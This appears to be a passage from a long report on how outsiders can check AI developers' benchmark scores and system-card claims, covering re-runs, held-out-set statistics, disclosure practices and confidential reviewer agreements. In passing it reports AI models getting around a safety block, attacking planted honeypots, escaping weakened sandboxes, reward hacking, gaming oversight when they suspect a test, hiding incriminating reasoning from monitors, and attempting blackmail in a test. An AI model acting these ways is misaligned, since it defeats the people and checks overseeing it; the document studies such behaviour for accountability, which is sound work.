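Outsiders who repeat a developer's test sometimes get a different result. Vals AI, which created the FinanceAgent test of financial analysis, measured 55.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, averaged over eight trials. Anthropic measured 61.07% with the same thinking budget and context length. Anthropic's score was almost the same, 61.03%, with a much longer context, so context length probably didn't cause the difference between the companies' results. The system card includes both companies' figures but does not explain why they differ.

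Only a few re-runs from 2026 come with scores from both the developer and an outside evaluator. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports one for a puzzle solver that uses OpenAI's models. Land measured 76.11% on the public tasks, and ARC Prize measured 72.9% on the semi-private ones.

Land gives three likely reasons for the gap. The solver may do slightly worse on unfamiliar tasks, OpenAI's service was unstable during the official run, and the mode that prevents OpenAI from retaining data also disables tools. Protecting the tasks therefore changed the test conditions, and the gap cannot be attributed to overfitting alone.

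Other re-runs agree with the original figures, including the Center for AI Safety's re-run of GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Pro. According to a footnote in OpenAI's Astra announcement, the creators of OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, reproduced the Claude results on its offline tasks. The announcement lists 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 on those tasks. However, re-running a model on public tasks would not show whether it had trained on them.

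### How many held-out items are enough

Suppose a model scores 80% on 500 public items and 74% on 100 held-out items. The standard error of a score, which measures how much it typically varies by chance, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the score and *n* the number of items. For the gap between two independent scores, the squares of the two standard errors add up:

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 500 + 0.74 × 0.26 / 100) = 0.047

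The 6-point gap is 1.3 times its standard error of 4.7 points. If the model were equally good at both sets, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in five. With 1,000 held-out items, the standard error would fall to 2.3 points and the same gap would be 2.7 standard errors, which chance would produce less than one time in a hundred. The gap would reach 2 standard errors, a common threshold, with about 330 held-out items.

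The calculation assumes that both sets are random samples from the same pool, so they are equally difficult on average. It also assumes that each item gives one pass or fail result, that nobody picked the best of several runs, and that the items are independent. Ten bugs from one codebase, for example, provide less evidence than ten unrelated bugs.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the public and held-out items are equally difficult. If the held-out items were 3 points harder, that would explain half of the 6-point gap, and the remaining 3 points would be only 1.3 standard errors even with 1,000 items. Test owners may not know which set is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private games as much more difficult than the public ones, but ARC Prize's later testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones.

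ARC Prize accepts a submission's score only if its public and semi-private results differ by no more than 10 points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 or 15 on ARC-AGI-3. Land's gap of 3.2 points would narrowly exceed the current ARC-AGI-2 limit. But that benchmark has only 120 semi-private tasks, so a score near 73% has a standard error of about 4 points, and an honest submission could easily exceed the limit by chance. ARC Prize closely matches the difficulty of the two sets, which should reduce this risk somewhat.

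Much larger gaps between public and held-out scores are harder to dismiss. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* lists a 2020 program that scored 39% on ARC-AGI-1's public tasks and 17% on its semi-private ones. Another entry scored 42% and 43%, so a difference in difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

A claim that a new model beats an old one is better tested by running both on the same held-out items, because any difference in difficulty from the public set then affects both. Suppose the old model scores 64% and the new one 74%. If we treat the two results as independent, that lead is 1.5 standard errors with 100 items and 4.9 with 1,000. FrontierMath's planned set had only 50 problems. A score near 50% would have a standard error of 7 points, so the set could reveal only a large benefit from OpenAI's access.

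### Checking a private test

Keeping a test private protects it from contamination but also hides its graders and any errors like those in FrontierMath. There are several ways to let outsiders check more.

The owner can publish a sample of items with their graders. As with training environments, the sample has to be random and fairly large. This method is quick, but the published items can no longer serve as held-out items. ARC Prize's 25 public games cannot serve as a sample of the 110 hidden ones, because ARC Prize deliberately made the two sets different.

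Another option is to retire the whole set after a while and publish everything. ARC Prize already releases a new version of its benchmark about once a year, so the scores people watch come from fresh tasks. If the owner also published the old items, graders and transcripts, anyone could look for exploits and wrong answers. The drawback is that customers and regulators may have acted on a score long before anyone discovers it was wrong.

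Angulo and colleagues recommend publishing the procedure that generates the test items, so outsiders can inspect it and create fresh tests. This works best for tasks that a program can produce and grade. But a developer could use the same procedure to generate training tasks, and its model would then be tested on new items of a type it had already trained on.

An outside audit can be done before anyone relies on the score, and it does not use up any test items. Someone independent of both the owner and the developer examines the items, the graders and a sample of transcripts under a confidentiality agreement, then publishes the number of flaws found. Readers have to trust the auditor, but they no longer have to rely on the owner alone. Double-blind testing, which hides the test from the developer and the model from the tester, would not replace such an audit because it would not fix a flawed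 grader.

ARC Prize has an independent academic panel that reviews its scoring methods, data security and publication standards, but not every result. Epoch needs OpenAI's written permission to share the FrontierMath problems that OpenAI commissioned, so to see these problems an auditor would need the consent of a company whose models the benchmark ranks.

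## What model and system cards disclose now

Developers publish a system card, which some call a model card, with a model to describe its testing and safeguards. It is a natural place for all four disclosures. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) with the model on 3 September 2026. Anthropic's newest card covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. The two are again versions of one model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through that card section by section in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

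| Disclosure | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra card (September 2026) | Anthropic, recent cards |
|---|---|---|
| Reward specification | Two general paragraphs on training, and a statement elsewhere that training penalises cheating | A general summary that has barely changed between cards (5.2, November 2026), and an account of environments that rewarded guessing credentials (5.1, September 2026) |
| Evaluation suite | The exact length adjustment for health scores, but private tasks for a large coding simulation | A correction to the token budget of one test (Opus 4.8, May 2026) |
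| Hacking rates | Attacks on a planted shortcut in 0% of runs, compared with 55.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Sections on hacking in training and on impossible tasks (5.2, November 2026) |
| Held-out results | Two tests of behaviour that OpenAI built after training ended | A score on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private tasks, measured by ARC Prize (Opus 4.5, November 2025) |

The first row falls well short of what some open-weight developers provide. Xiaomi, for example, released environments and their graders with MiMo-V2.6.

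### What the cards reveal about training

The Astra card's section on data and training has two paragraphs about how OpenAI made the model. The first describes diverse datasets and a filtering process that, among other things, reduces personal information. The second explains that reinforcement learning teaches OpenAI's models to think before answering, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. This could describe almost any reasoning model. The section doesn't name any tasks, environments or graders.

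In its card for Astra, OpenAI also warns that the scores shown for older models may come from later versions of those models and differ from the scores published at launch. It adds that its graders and datasets change over time, so scores from earlier safety evaluations are generally not comparable. Comparisons between Astra and older models should therefore use scores from the same card.

The sections on behaviour are more specific about the reward. OpenAI states that its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions when they come up in other tasks. It is also "fairly confident" that there was no significant direct grading pressure on Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it answers. An outsider would need to see the graders to confirm either claim. A penalty only works on cheating that the developer detects, and its effect also depends on its size. One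 of the models in *Steering RL Training* learned to hack despite a penalty.

Anthropic's general summaries are no more specific. Mowshowitz found no meaningful differences between the training summary in the 5.2 card and earlier versions. Anthropic's online summary for Claude Sonnet 5.5 begins with the statement that the company pretrained the model on "large, diverse datasets to acquire language capabilities". The Fable 5.1 card's description of computer-use environments that rewarded guessing credentials was much more useful, because readers could learn from it which skill to be suspicious of.

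### Which tests came after training

OpenAI revised the Astra card several times in September and logged the changes at the top. On 9 September it rewrote the alignment section to explain which tests it had built after training. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a launch-day summary, reports the same headline results without the sentence that now directs readers to this explanation.

Astra cannot have trained on either of two tests, although it may have trained on similar situations. The first test begins just after a separate model, called Auto-review, has blocked a command as unsafe. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. The second begins after the model meets an obstacle such as an access-denied error. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

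OpenAI makes a weaker claim about a third test, which uses some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. OpenAI planted a second flag in the test infrastructure as a honeypot, a shortcut that a well-behaved model should leave alone. Sol made a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did and solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs.

OpenAI says it developed this test after the Hugging Face incident and did not build honeypot training environments specifically to target it. It does not say that training had finished by then. Because training penalised cheating on other tasks, OpenAI treats the result as a test of whether the model also avoids cheating when the opportunity is unfamiliar. That interpretation is reasonable, but readers could not have known to make it if OpenAI had not disclosed the penalty.

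OpenAI also warns in the card that a rate of zero does not show that Astra would respect every boundary and, to its credit, includes a result that supports the warning. In simulated cybersecurity challenges run by AISI, Astra took malicious actions, such as attacking open-source providers, in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

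The design of some of the card's other comparisons favours Astra. One set of tests uses prompts that attacker models wrote to get past the safeguards of earlier GPT models. Half of the prompts in each test came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, which is a good check on Astra. But the older models score lower partly because of how OpenAI made the prompts, as it acknowledges, so the gap overstates the improvement.

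All of these tests measure behaviour rather than ability. To support a capability claim in the same way, a developer would have to report which capability tests it wrote after training. OpenAI in effect did this with the recent vulnerabilities in its internal ExploitBench.

### Corrections and what they leave out

On 22 September, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on the medical benchmark HealthBench to correct a misconfiguration in the original runs. Neither the log entry nor the note above the table of scores gives the old values or explains what was misconfigured, so readers of either cannot tell how large the error was, whether it raised or lowered the scores, or whether it could have affected other tests. Someone with an archived copy could recover the old values, as Forlini did for the launch announcement, but not the cause of the error.

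Anthropic published a more informative correction in March 2026, when it lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, from 74.72% to 74.01%. An improved detector had found nine more cases in which the model reached the answer in an unintended way. Anthropic marked those nine answers as wrong instead of running the test again. A reader can calculate from these figures that each question is worth about 0.08 percentage points and that the test has roughly 1,270 questions.

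The entry also states that Anthropic re-verified only the best-scoring single-agent configuration. The other single-agent scores may therefore still include a few solutions of this kind, which would slightly understate the best configuration's lead.

A short correction can matter to someone repeating a test. Six days after publishing its card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic changed "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" in the description of one evaluation. Anyone who had followed the original wording would have imposed a token limit that Anthropic had not, and might have attributed a lower score to the model rather than to the limit.

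Anthropic also admitted that it had misdescribed its training on ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Corrections like these are voluntary and sometimes embarrassing, and they should generally raise a reader's confidence in the developer, because a card with no corrections may be one that nobody checked.

OpenAI's log includes changes to definitions as well as numbers. Astra sometimes reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored, which OpenAI calls verbalised metagaming. When a model acts on such reasoning in a way that defeats the purpose of the test, OpenAI now calls it oversight gaming, where its previous card used the term "undermining evaluation validity". OpenAI also removed a plot that compared metrics, saying this would reduce confusion, and added examples of the reasoning its monitor had flagged.

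The examples let readers judge whether the monitor is too strict or too lenient. OpenAI suggests treating tests with a lot of metagaming much like contaminated ones. It also reports that metagaming rose slightly during Astra's training, by an amount that varied between datasets, so the problem is not limited to the final evaluations.

### Anthropic's newest card

Anthropic's 5.2 card covers several aspects of reward hacking, including hacking during training, impossible tasks, sandbox escapes and the model's awareness of graders, according to Mowshowitz's numbered headings, which follow the card. It is welcome that the card again includes a section on impossible tasks. If Anthropic kept the tasks and instructions the same, readers can compare the new rates with those for Opus 4.7 and earlier models.

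The sandbox test is a good example of how Anthropic reports a test environment. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, an isolated environment that the model is not supposed to leave, and ran more than 1,800 scenarios in it, most of which could be solved only by escaping. Anthropic then counted how often each model used credentials or files outside the sandbox.

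| Model | Scenarios in which the model used something outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Because the number of scenarios is public, readers can estimate which differences could be due to chance. The gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is about four scenarios, which chance could easily produce. The fall from 21% for Mythos 5.1 is far too large to be due to chance.

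Better behaviour may not explain all of the improvement, though. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that recognises the weakened sandbox as a test might stay inside for that reason alone.

The card measures evaluation awareness, but cheema (2026) argues in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the results are hard to use. An automated investigator examines each audit transcript with tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that those readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus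 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

In cheema's view, confusing wording and incomplete results leave the true prevalence unclear. Anthropic also gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness improves or worsens the model's behavior. The objection is fair, but cheema could raise it only because Anthropic published the scale and the cut-off.

Anthropic's headline capability result for Mythos 5.2 comes from its CVE Rediscovery benchmark, on which the model found 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities. Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled found 81.3%. The gap of 8.3 points is about seven standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Contamination could explain it, because all of the vulnerabilities had already been published. A separate score for vulnerabilities published after training ended would largely settle whether it does.

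Some claims in the cards are conclusions drawn from internal data. Anthropic states in the summary of its Claude Opus 5.5 card that its internal measures do not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of its development. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed a related threshold, citing a METR report that put the acceleration of AI research at Anthropic at about 1.9 times and possibly as high as 3. To judge between the two positions, an outsider would need to know what Anthropic measured and how it separated the effect of AI from other factors.

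### Long passages and checkable ones

The Astra card describes a coding simulation in detail. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding tool. It kept each conversation up to the last turn and had both Astra and Sol produce a new final turn. Another model simulated the tool responses, and a monitor labelled any misbehaviour. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73.

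Readers can check the percentages and confirm that the gap is about 3.8 standard errors if the flags are treated as independent. They cannot check much else because the tasks, the simulated tools and the monitor are all private. The four examples are all of behaviour the monitor flagged, so readers cannot use them to learn what it missed.

The monitor flagged misbehaviour based on each model's chain of thought, and OpenAI reports in the same card that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Part of the drop in flags could therefore reflect misbehaviour that had become harder to see.

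OpenAI also tested whether Astra behaved well because it recognised the simulation. It found signs of this in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's. After OpenAI excluded the affected tasks, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This check is useful, but it also relies on what the models wrote in their reasoning. OpenAI recommends the simulation mainly as an additional signal about risk inside the company.

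The card's explanation of its HealthBench scores takes only a paragraph, and a reader with a calculator can check it. Answers of 2,000 characters get no adjustment. Longer answers lose a fixed number of points for every additional 500 characters, and shorter ones gain points at the same rate:

adjusted score = original score − penalty × (average length − 2,000) / 500

On HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' uses of AI, the penalty is 1.47 points per 500 characters. Astra's original score was 68.2 and its answers averaged 3,185 characters, so its adjusted score should be 68.2 − 1.47 × (3,185 − 2,000) / 500 = 64.7, which is the score OpenAI reports. The same calculation for Sol gives 60.5, which also matches OpenAI's figure.

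Publishing the rule and the original scores also lets readers see how much depends on the adjustment. On the standard HealthBench, the penalty is 2.99 points, and it reverses the comparison between Astra and GPT-5.5:

| HealthBench score | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 56.9 | −1.5 |
| Adjusted for length | 56.5 | 58.3 | +1.8 |

OpenAI has a good reason for the adjustment, because a longer answer can meet more of a rubric's criteria without being more useful. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar problem in rubric-based training. Readers who disagree can use the original scores. But outsiders cannot tell from the calculation whether the original scores are right. The misconfigured runs would probably have passed the same check, because a wrong score adjusted correctly still looks consistent. To catch that error, outsiders would need to re-run the evaluation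 or see the transcripts.

### An outside audit of the disclosures

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) compares what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026 on how well someone can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought. That subject overlaps with capability claims because detectors of reward hacking often rely on the same text.

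They first listed 21 things a developer could disclose. They scored each from 1 to 5 on how informative it is, whether a method for measuring it exists, whether outsiders can verify it, how easily the developer can collect it, and how willing the developer is likely to be to disclose it, for a maximum total of 25. From these they chose five indicators, one combining two items and another consisting of three tests. They then marked three developers' disclosure of each indicator as full, partial or not reported, and all three received identical marks.

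| Indicator | Total score (out of 25) | Verifiable by outsiders (out of 5) | All three developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside access to the raw chain of thought, and details of the model's architecture | 22 and 17 | 5 and 3 | Partial |
| Whether people can read the chain of thought | 18 | 4 | Partial |
| Whether it reflects the model's actual reasoning | 19 to 20 | 4 | Partial |
| How much harmful behaviour the monitor catches | 19 | 3 | Partial |
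| How much the chain of thought helps the monitor | 16 | 2 | Full |

The only indicator that all three developers disclose in full is also the hardest of the five for outsiders to verify. Davies and Bearman note that current disclosures are difficult to replicate because they rest mostly on the developers' private tests and configurations. Full marks on all five indicators would therefore show that the developers had reported the right things, but not that their numbers were correct.

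Specifications of reinforcement learning environments, the closest item on the list to a reward specification, scored 13 and tied for 16th out of 21. They received 4 for informativeness but 2 each for verifiability and developers' likely willingness to disclose them. The item on whether training put direct pressure on the chain of thought, the subject of OpenAI's "fairly confident" statement, scored 5 for informativeness and 1 for verifiability. These scores concern monitoring. Environment code would probably score higher on a list designed for capability claims, because a reviewer can run a grader and look for flaws.

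Davies and Bearman acknowledge that they defined only the scores of 1 and 5, so the scores in between reflect their own judgement. In the original version of the study, one author assigned the scores and the other reviewed them. They consulted about ten researchers, but nobody scored the items independently, so they describe the exact rankings as indicative.

The marks are also coarse. "Partial" can mean that a developer tested only one domain, published in a research paper instead of a card, or gave summaries instead of raw data. For example, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are both marked partial for testing whether the chain of thought reflects the model's reasoning. Anthropic publishes scores in its system cards, while Google DeepMind has covered the subject in separate research and does not report such tests systematically in its safety reports.

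The audit does not prescribe particular tests, partly to make the indicators harder to game. As a result, two developers can both disclose an indicator and still publish numbers that nobody can compare. Google DeepMind's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon comes closest to a common measure, because it rates readability the way Davies and Bearman propose.

### Why developers stop where they do

Davies and Bearman collect several of the reasons developers give for withholding some of this material. Anthropic would "generally seek" to share details of a model's architecture with outside evaluators when those details are highly relevant to a risk assessment, but sees "a high risk of inadvertent leaks". Google DeepMind may give evaluators the raw chain of thought if this is proportionate to a specific goal. Sharing raw reasoning is risky because other companies could use it to train their own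 models, and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman expect developers to be much less willing to disclose details of the training setup, because these are highly sensitive commercially.

OpenAI voluntarily disclosed that Astra's chain of thought had become substantially harder to monitor, and attracted considerable scrutiny for it. It released the model anyway, which Davies and Bearman take as a sign that reputational pressure alone may not be enough to preserve monitorability. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published similar concerns about their own newest models, so the cards do include bad news that outsiders hadn't already found.

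The reasons for secrecy apply mainly to architecture, raw reasoning and training methods. They do not justify omitting the old score from a correction, or omitting from a card the date when the developer wrote each test. OpenAI's September revision gave some of those dates in a few sentences. In its BrowseComp entry, Anthropic gave the old and corrected scores and the number of answers it had reclassified.

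## The case for confidentiality and the replies to it

Developers give several reasons for keeping graders and tests private. Together they form an argument with three premises:

1. Reward specifications and tests are valuable to the developer, or dangerous in the wrong hands.
2. Disclosure would destroy that value or cause harm.
3. The damage would outweigh the gain in trust.

The conclusion that a developer should keep its reward specifications and evaluation suites private follows only if the premises hold for every kind of disclosure and every recipient. Grader code might help a competitor even if the rate of reward hacking would not, and publication might do harm even if a confidential review would not.

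The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of companies that build frontier models, sets out much of this case in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The Forum supports outside assessment and accepts that an assessor who repeats a test may need everything from the exact prompts to the scoring rubrics. But it wants assessors to receive only the information they need, and only after they have shown they can protect it. It warns that exact replication may be infeasible if it would reveal sensitive techniques or if it depends on infrastructure that the company cannot securely share. Detailed documentation of safeguards could also help people get around them.

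The developers' strongest argument is that a company can support its claims to a few qualified people without giving its methods to everyone else. This is a serious objection to publication, but it assumes that someone outside the company sees the material.

Whether the damage from disclosure outweighs the trust it builds also depends on who is judging. The developer suffers most of the damage, while customers, regulators and competitors get most of the benefit, so a developer that considers only its own interests will probably disclose too little. It can fairly reply that a company that discloses alone helps its rivals, which is a good reason to want the same rules for everyone.

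### Six reasons to withhold

Competitors could copy published environments and graders. This concern applies most to the reward specification and to any tests a developer wrote for its own use. At the prices Barber and Denain report, a set of 10,000 tasks would cost $2 million to $20 million, and a competitor could download a published set for free. METR read unpublished details of how Anthropic filters its data and trains its models, and agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that publishing them would plausibly benefit competitors. The size of the benefit is unclear, since competitors have their own environments and need computing power to use any they copy.

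The best reply is that outsiders can learn a lot from less valuable material, such as a catalogue of environment types or the code of environments that the developer no longer uses. Hacking rates reveal almost nothing to competitors, because the number of hacked passes among 80 can take only 81 values, and knowing it doesn't help anyone write a grader.

The evidence is much stronger for the worry that published tests will enter later training data, as material from SWE-bench Verified and AIME did. This risk is a good reason to withhold an evaluation suite's items and answers, and a decisive one for a held-out set, which would become an ordinary public test if published. It is no reason to withhold the number of items, the token limit, the harness or the margin of error, because none of these contains an answer. Grader code is a harder case because it can contain answers, as the `median` grader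 does for both of its tests. A developer can publish such code after it stops using the test.

Models could also learn grader flaws from a published description. This concern applies to grader code in both training and evaluation, and to any examples that a developer publishes with its hacking rates. The 70,000 documents about exploits that Golechha and colleagues used helped only some of their models learn to hack. A few published examples would expose models to far less of this material, unless many other pages copied them. Secrecy also offers little protection, since the model in *Steering RL Training* found its grader's flaw in every run without having read about it.

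A developer can avoid most of this risk by fixing the flaw before publishing it, as is common in software security. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI privately informs the maker when it finds a vulnerability in another organisation's software, if possible with steps to reproduce it. OpenAI usually goes public only with the maker's consent, but reserves the right to inform others without it in some circumstances. Someone who finds a grader flaw could also tell the developer privately first, then publish the flaw and the number of scores it affected. The finder should set a deadline, because an AI developer may benefit from a flaw that raises its score, whereas a software maker usually wants a vulnerability fixed.

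Publishers can also add a canary string. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, ends with one.

Biology and cybersecurity tests may contain hazardous detail, such as the steps of a working attack. This is a sound reason to withhold test items, transcripts and any training environments that teach the same skills, but it does not apply to an ordinary mathematics test and rarely applies to a score. Specialist reviewers can examine the dangerous parts. According to Reuters, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

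CAISI has evaluated OpenAI's models in similar areas under a voluntary agreement, as OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes. CAISI also found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent and built an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI later published the success rate with a general description of the attack. A developer could describe a hazardous capability test at the same level of detail.

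Some of the material belongs to other people, such as environments that a developer bought from vendors and benchmarks that it doesn't own. The restrictions on FrontierMath are a clear example. There is less evidence about training environments, because the market is so closed that outsiders cannot tell how many contracts forbid disclosure. The developer could ask for the right to show environments to an auditor whenever it signs a new contract. When the developer owns the material, as OpenAI owns the FrontierMath problems it commissioned, it can give permission. A developer that promised to keep a vendor's code private may still be able to state how many environments it bought and how often its model hacked them.

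Lastly, people might misread early or incomplete results. Hacking rates are the easiest to misread, as the headline about GPT-5.6 Sol showed, and held-out scores can also mislead if the new items are harder. Publishing more information can often correct the misreading. In 2025 Anthropic reported a test in which Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail a fictional user. Scale AI's *I’m Afraid I Can’t Let You Do That* describes similar tests that Scale AI ran before Anthropic released its method, with notably different results. Scale AI had used only text, while Anthropic's model operated a graphical desktop, and Anthropic's prompt had more deliberately closed off the alternatives to blackmail. Readers needed both methods to understand why the results differed. The risk of misreading may justify a short delay while the developer checks its numbers, but it is a poor reason to withhold the method.

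Developers may also stop looking for problems if they have to publish what they find. METR acknowledges this danger, according to *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, PulseAugur's AI-written summary of a METR note. METR's suggestions include sharing some information only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries.

### What changes with a bound reviewer

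A bound reviewer is someone outside the developer who has agreed to keep its secrets. Most of the reasons above are weaker when only such a reviewer sees the material.

| Reason to withhold | What remains of it with a bound reviewer | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors could copy it | Reviewers remember what they saw and may later work for a rival | Restrictions on working for two developers at once |
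| Tests could enter training data | The reviewer might leak the items by accident | Review on the developer's own machines |
| Models could learn the flaws | Very little, unless the reviewer publishes them too early | A private report with a deadline for the repair |
| The content is hazardous | Someone could steal it from the reviewer | Specialist reviewers with strong security |
| Others hold rights | A contract may forbid showing it to anybody | A right to audit in new contracts |
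| People could misread it | The reviewer may make mistakes | A chance for the developer to correct factual errors |

The replies are weakest against the arguments from commercial secrecy and vendors' rights. Reviewers can reduce the risk to commercial secrets by handling information carefully. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six confidentiality levels, which staff mark on documents and chat channels. New employees practise answering sensitive questions in mock conversations. Within METR, only the researchers who work on a model's evaluation can see what that model writes. These measures can't make a reviewer forget a useful training method, so some risk always remains.

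The developers' agreements with outside assessors suggest that they accept the remaining risk for at least some training material. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering assessors source code and training and evaluation data, depending on what each assessment needs. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo Research will see results of reinforcement learning runs, including the rewards. OpenAI can still refuse particular requests, but it can hardly argue that no outsider should see its rewards if it shows them to Apollo.

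Evaluators also have information to protect. If an evaluator runs a private test on a developer's systems, for example, the developer may be able to record the questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that an evaluation should preserve both parties' privacy, and explores cryptographic and hardware methods for doing so.

METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report shows how much a confidential exchange can add. Anthropic had scanned its reinforcement learning environments for incentives to seek power. METR at first rated the public information on this as a significant issue, then lowered this to a minor issue after Anthropic privately shared more scan results and details of a human review. METR also learned that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments, which people had then checked in a more basic way. It recommended that the scan's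 prompt cover the incentives the scoring function creates more explicitly, a suggestion it could not have made from a published rating alone.

Anthropic also privately told METR about methodological problems in its own experiments on SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed. Opus 4.6 probably performed worse than Anthropic had reported. METR published this, so a confidential review gave the public a reason to doubt the reported capability score.

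### Who controls publication

A reviewer's private knowledge helps the public only if the reviewer can publish its conclusions. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI then called for "editorial independence". In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that both companies had nevertheless sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two unnamed people familiar with the talks said the companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October, out of concern for trade secrets. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

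Anthropic told Reuters that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said it normally redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

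The difference between redaction and approval may be smaller than it sounds. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If the developer also decides what counts as confidential, it can keep much of what it dislikes out of the published text without asking to approve it.

Evaluators may also soften a report on their own. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face incident after hearing from OpenAI. They said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions, and that they stood by their findings. But they acknowledged that their wish not to deter developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. No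 rule about redactions would remove that pressure, because the developer could still decline to invite them again.

Later agreements have resolved part of the dispute. According to Reuters, Anthropic announced on 15 October that it cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

OpenAI's terms from November are more restrictive in some respects. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's statement that OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Apollo Research's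 *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential to the agreement.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the nonprofit lab Transluce has editorial control over its report, subject to redactions, but cannot publish results for models that OpenAI uses only internally. It says a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. The committee could act on them, but outsiders could not use them to check a claim about an internal model.

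Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on so much of what the assessors investigate. OpenAI replies in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that standards for these assessments do not exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

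### How to check a claim of secrecy

A reader cannot judge whether a blacked-out passage deserved to be secret, but a reviewer who has read it can. METR has done this for two of Anthropic's reports on sabotage risk, the risk that a model's own actions contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text, and METR published its judgement on four criteria:

- Scope: what kind of information the developer removed, and how much.
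- Justification: whether the reviewer agrees with the reasons the developer gives in public.
- Balance: whether the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the developer's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
- Materiality: whether any redaction matters to a point on which the reviewer disagrees with the report.

In the first review, from October 2025, METR found that the redactions were relatively small and the reasons given for them were accurate. The redactions covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains models, how its models differ from one generation to the next, and the status of its internal research. Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred, which assured readers that it had not cut anything elsewhere.

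METR considered only two subjects material to its assessment: how Anthropic had ruled out dramatic differences in capability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, and how Opus 4 differed from Opus 4.1. It thought Anthropic was right to redact the details, but recommended including a summary. The final report disclosed that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in training methods.

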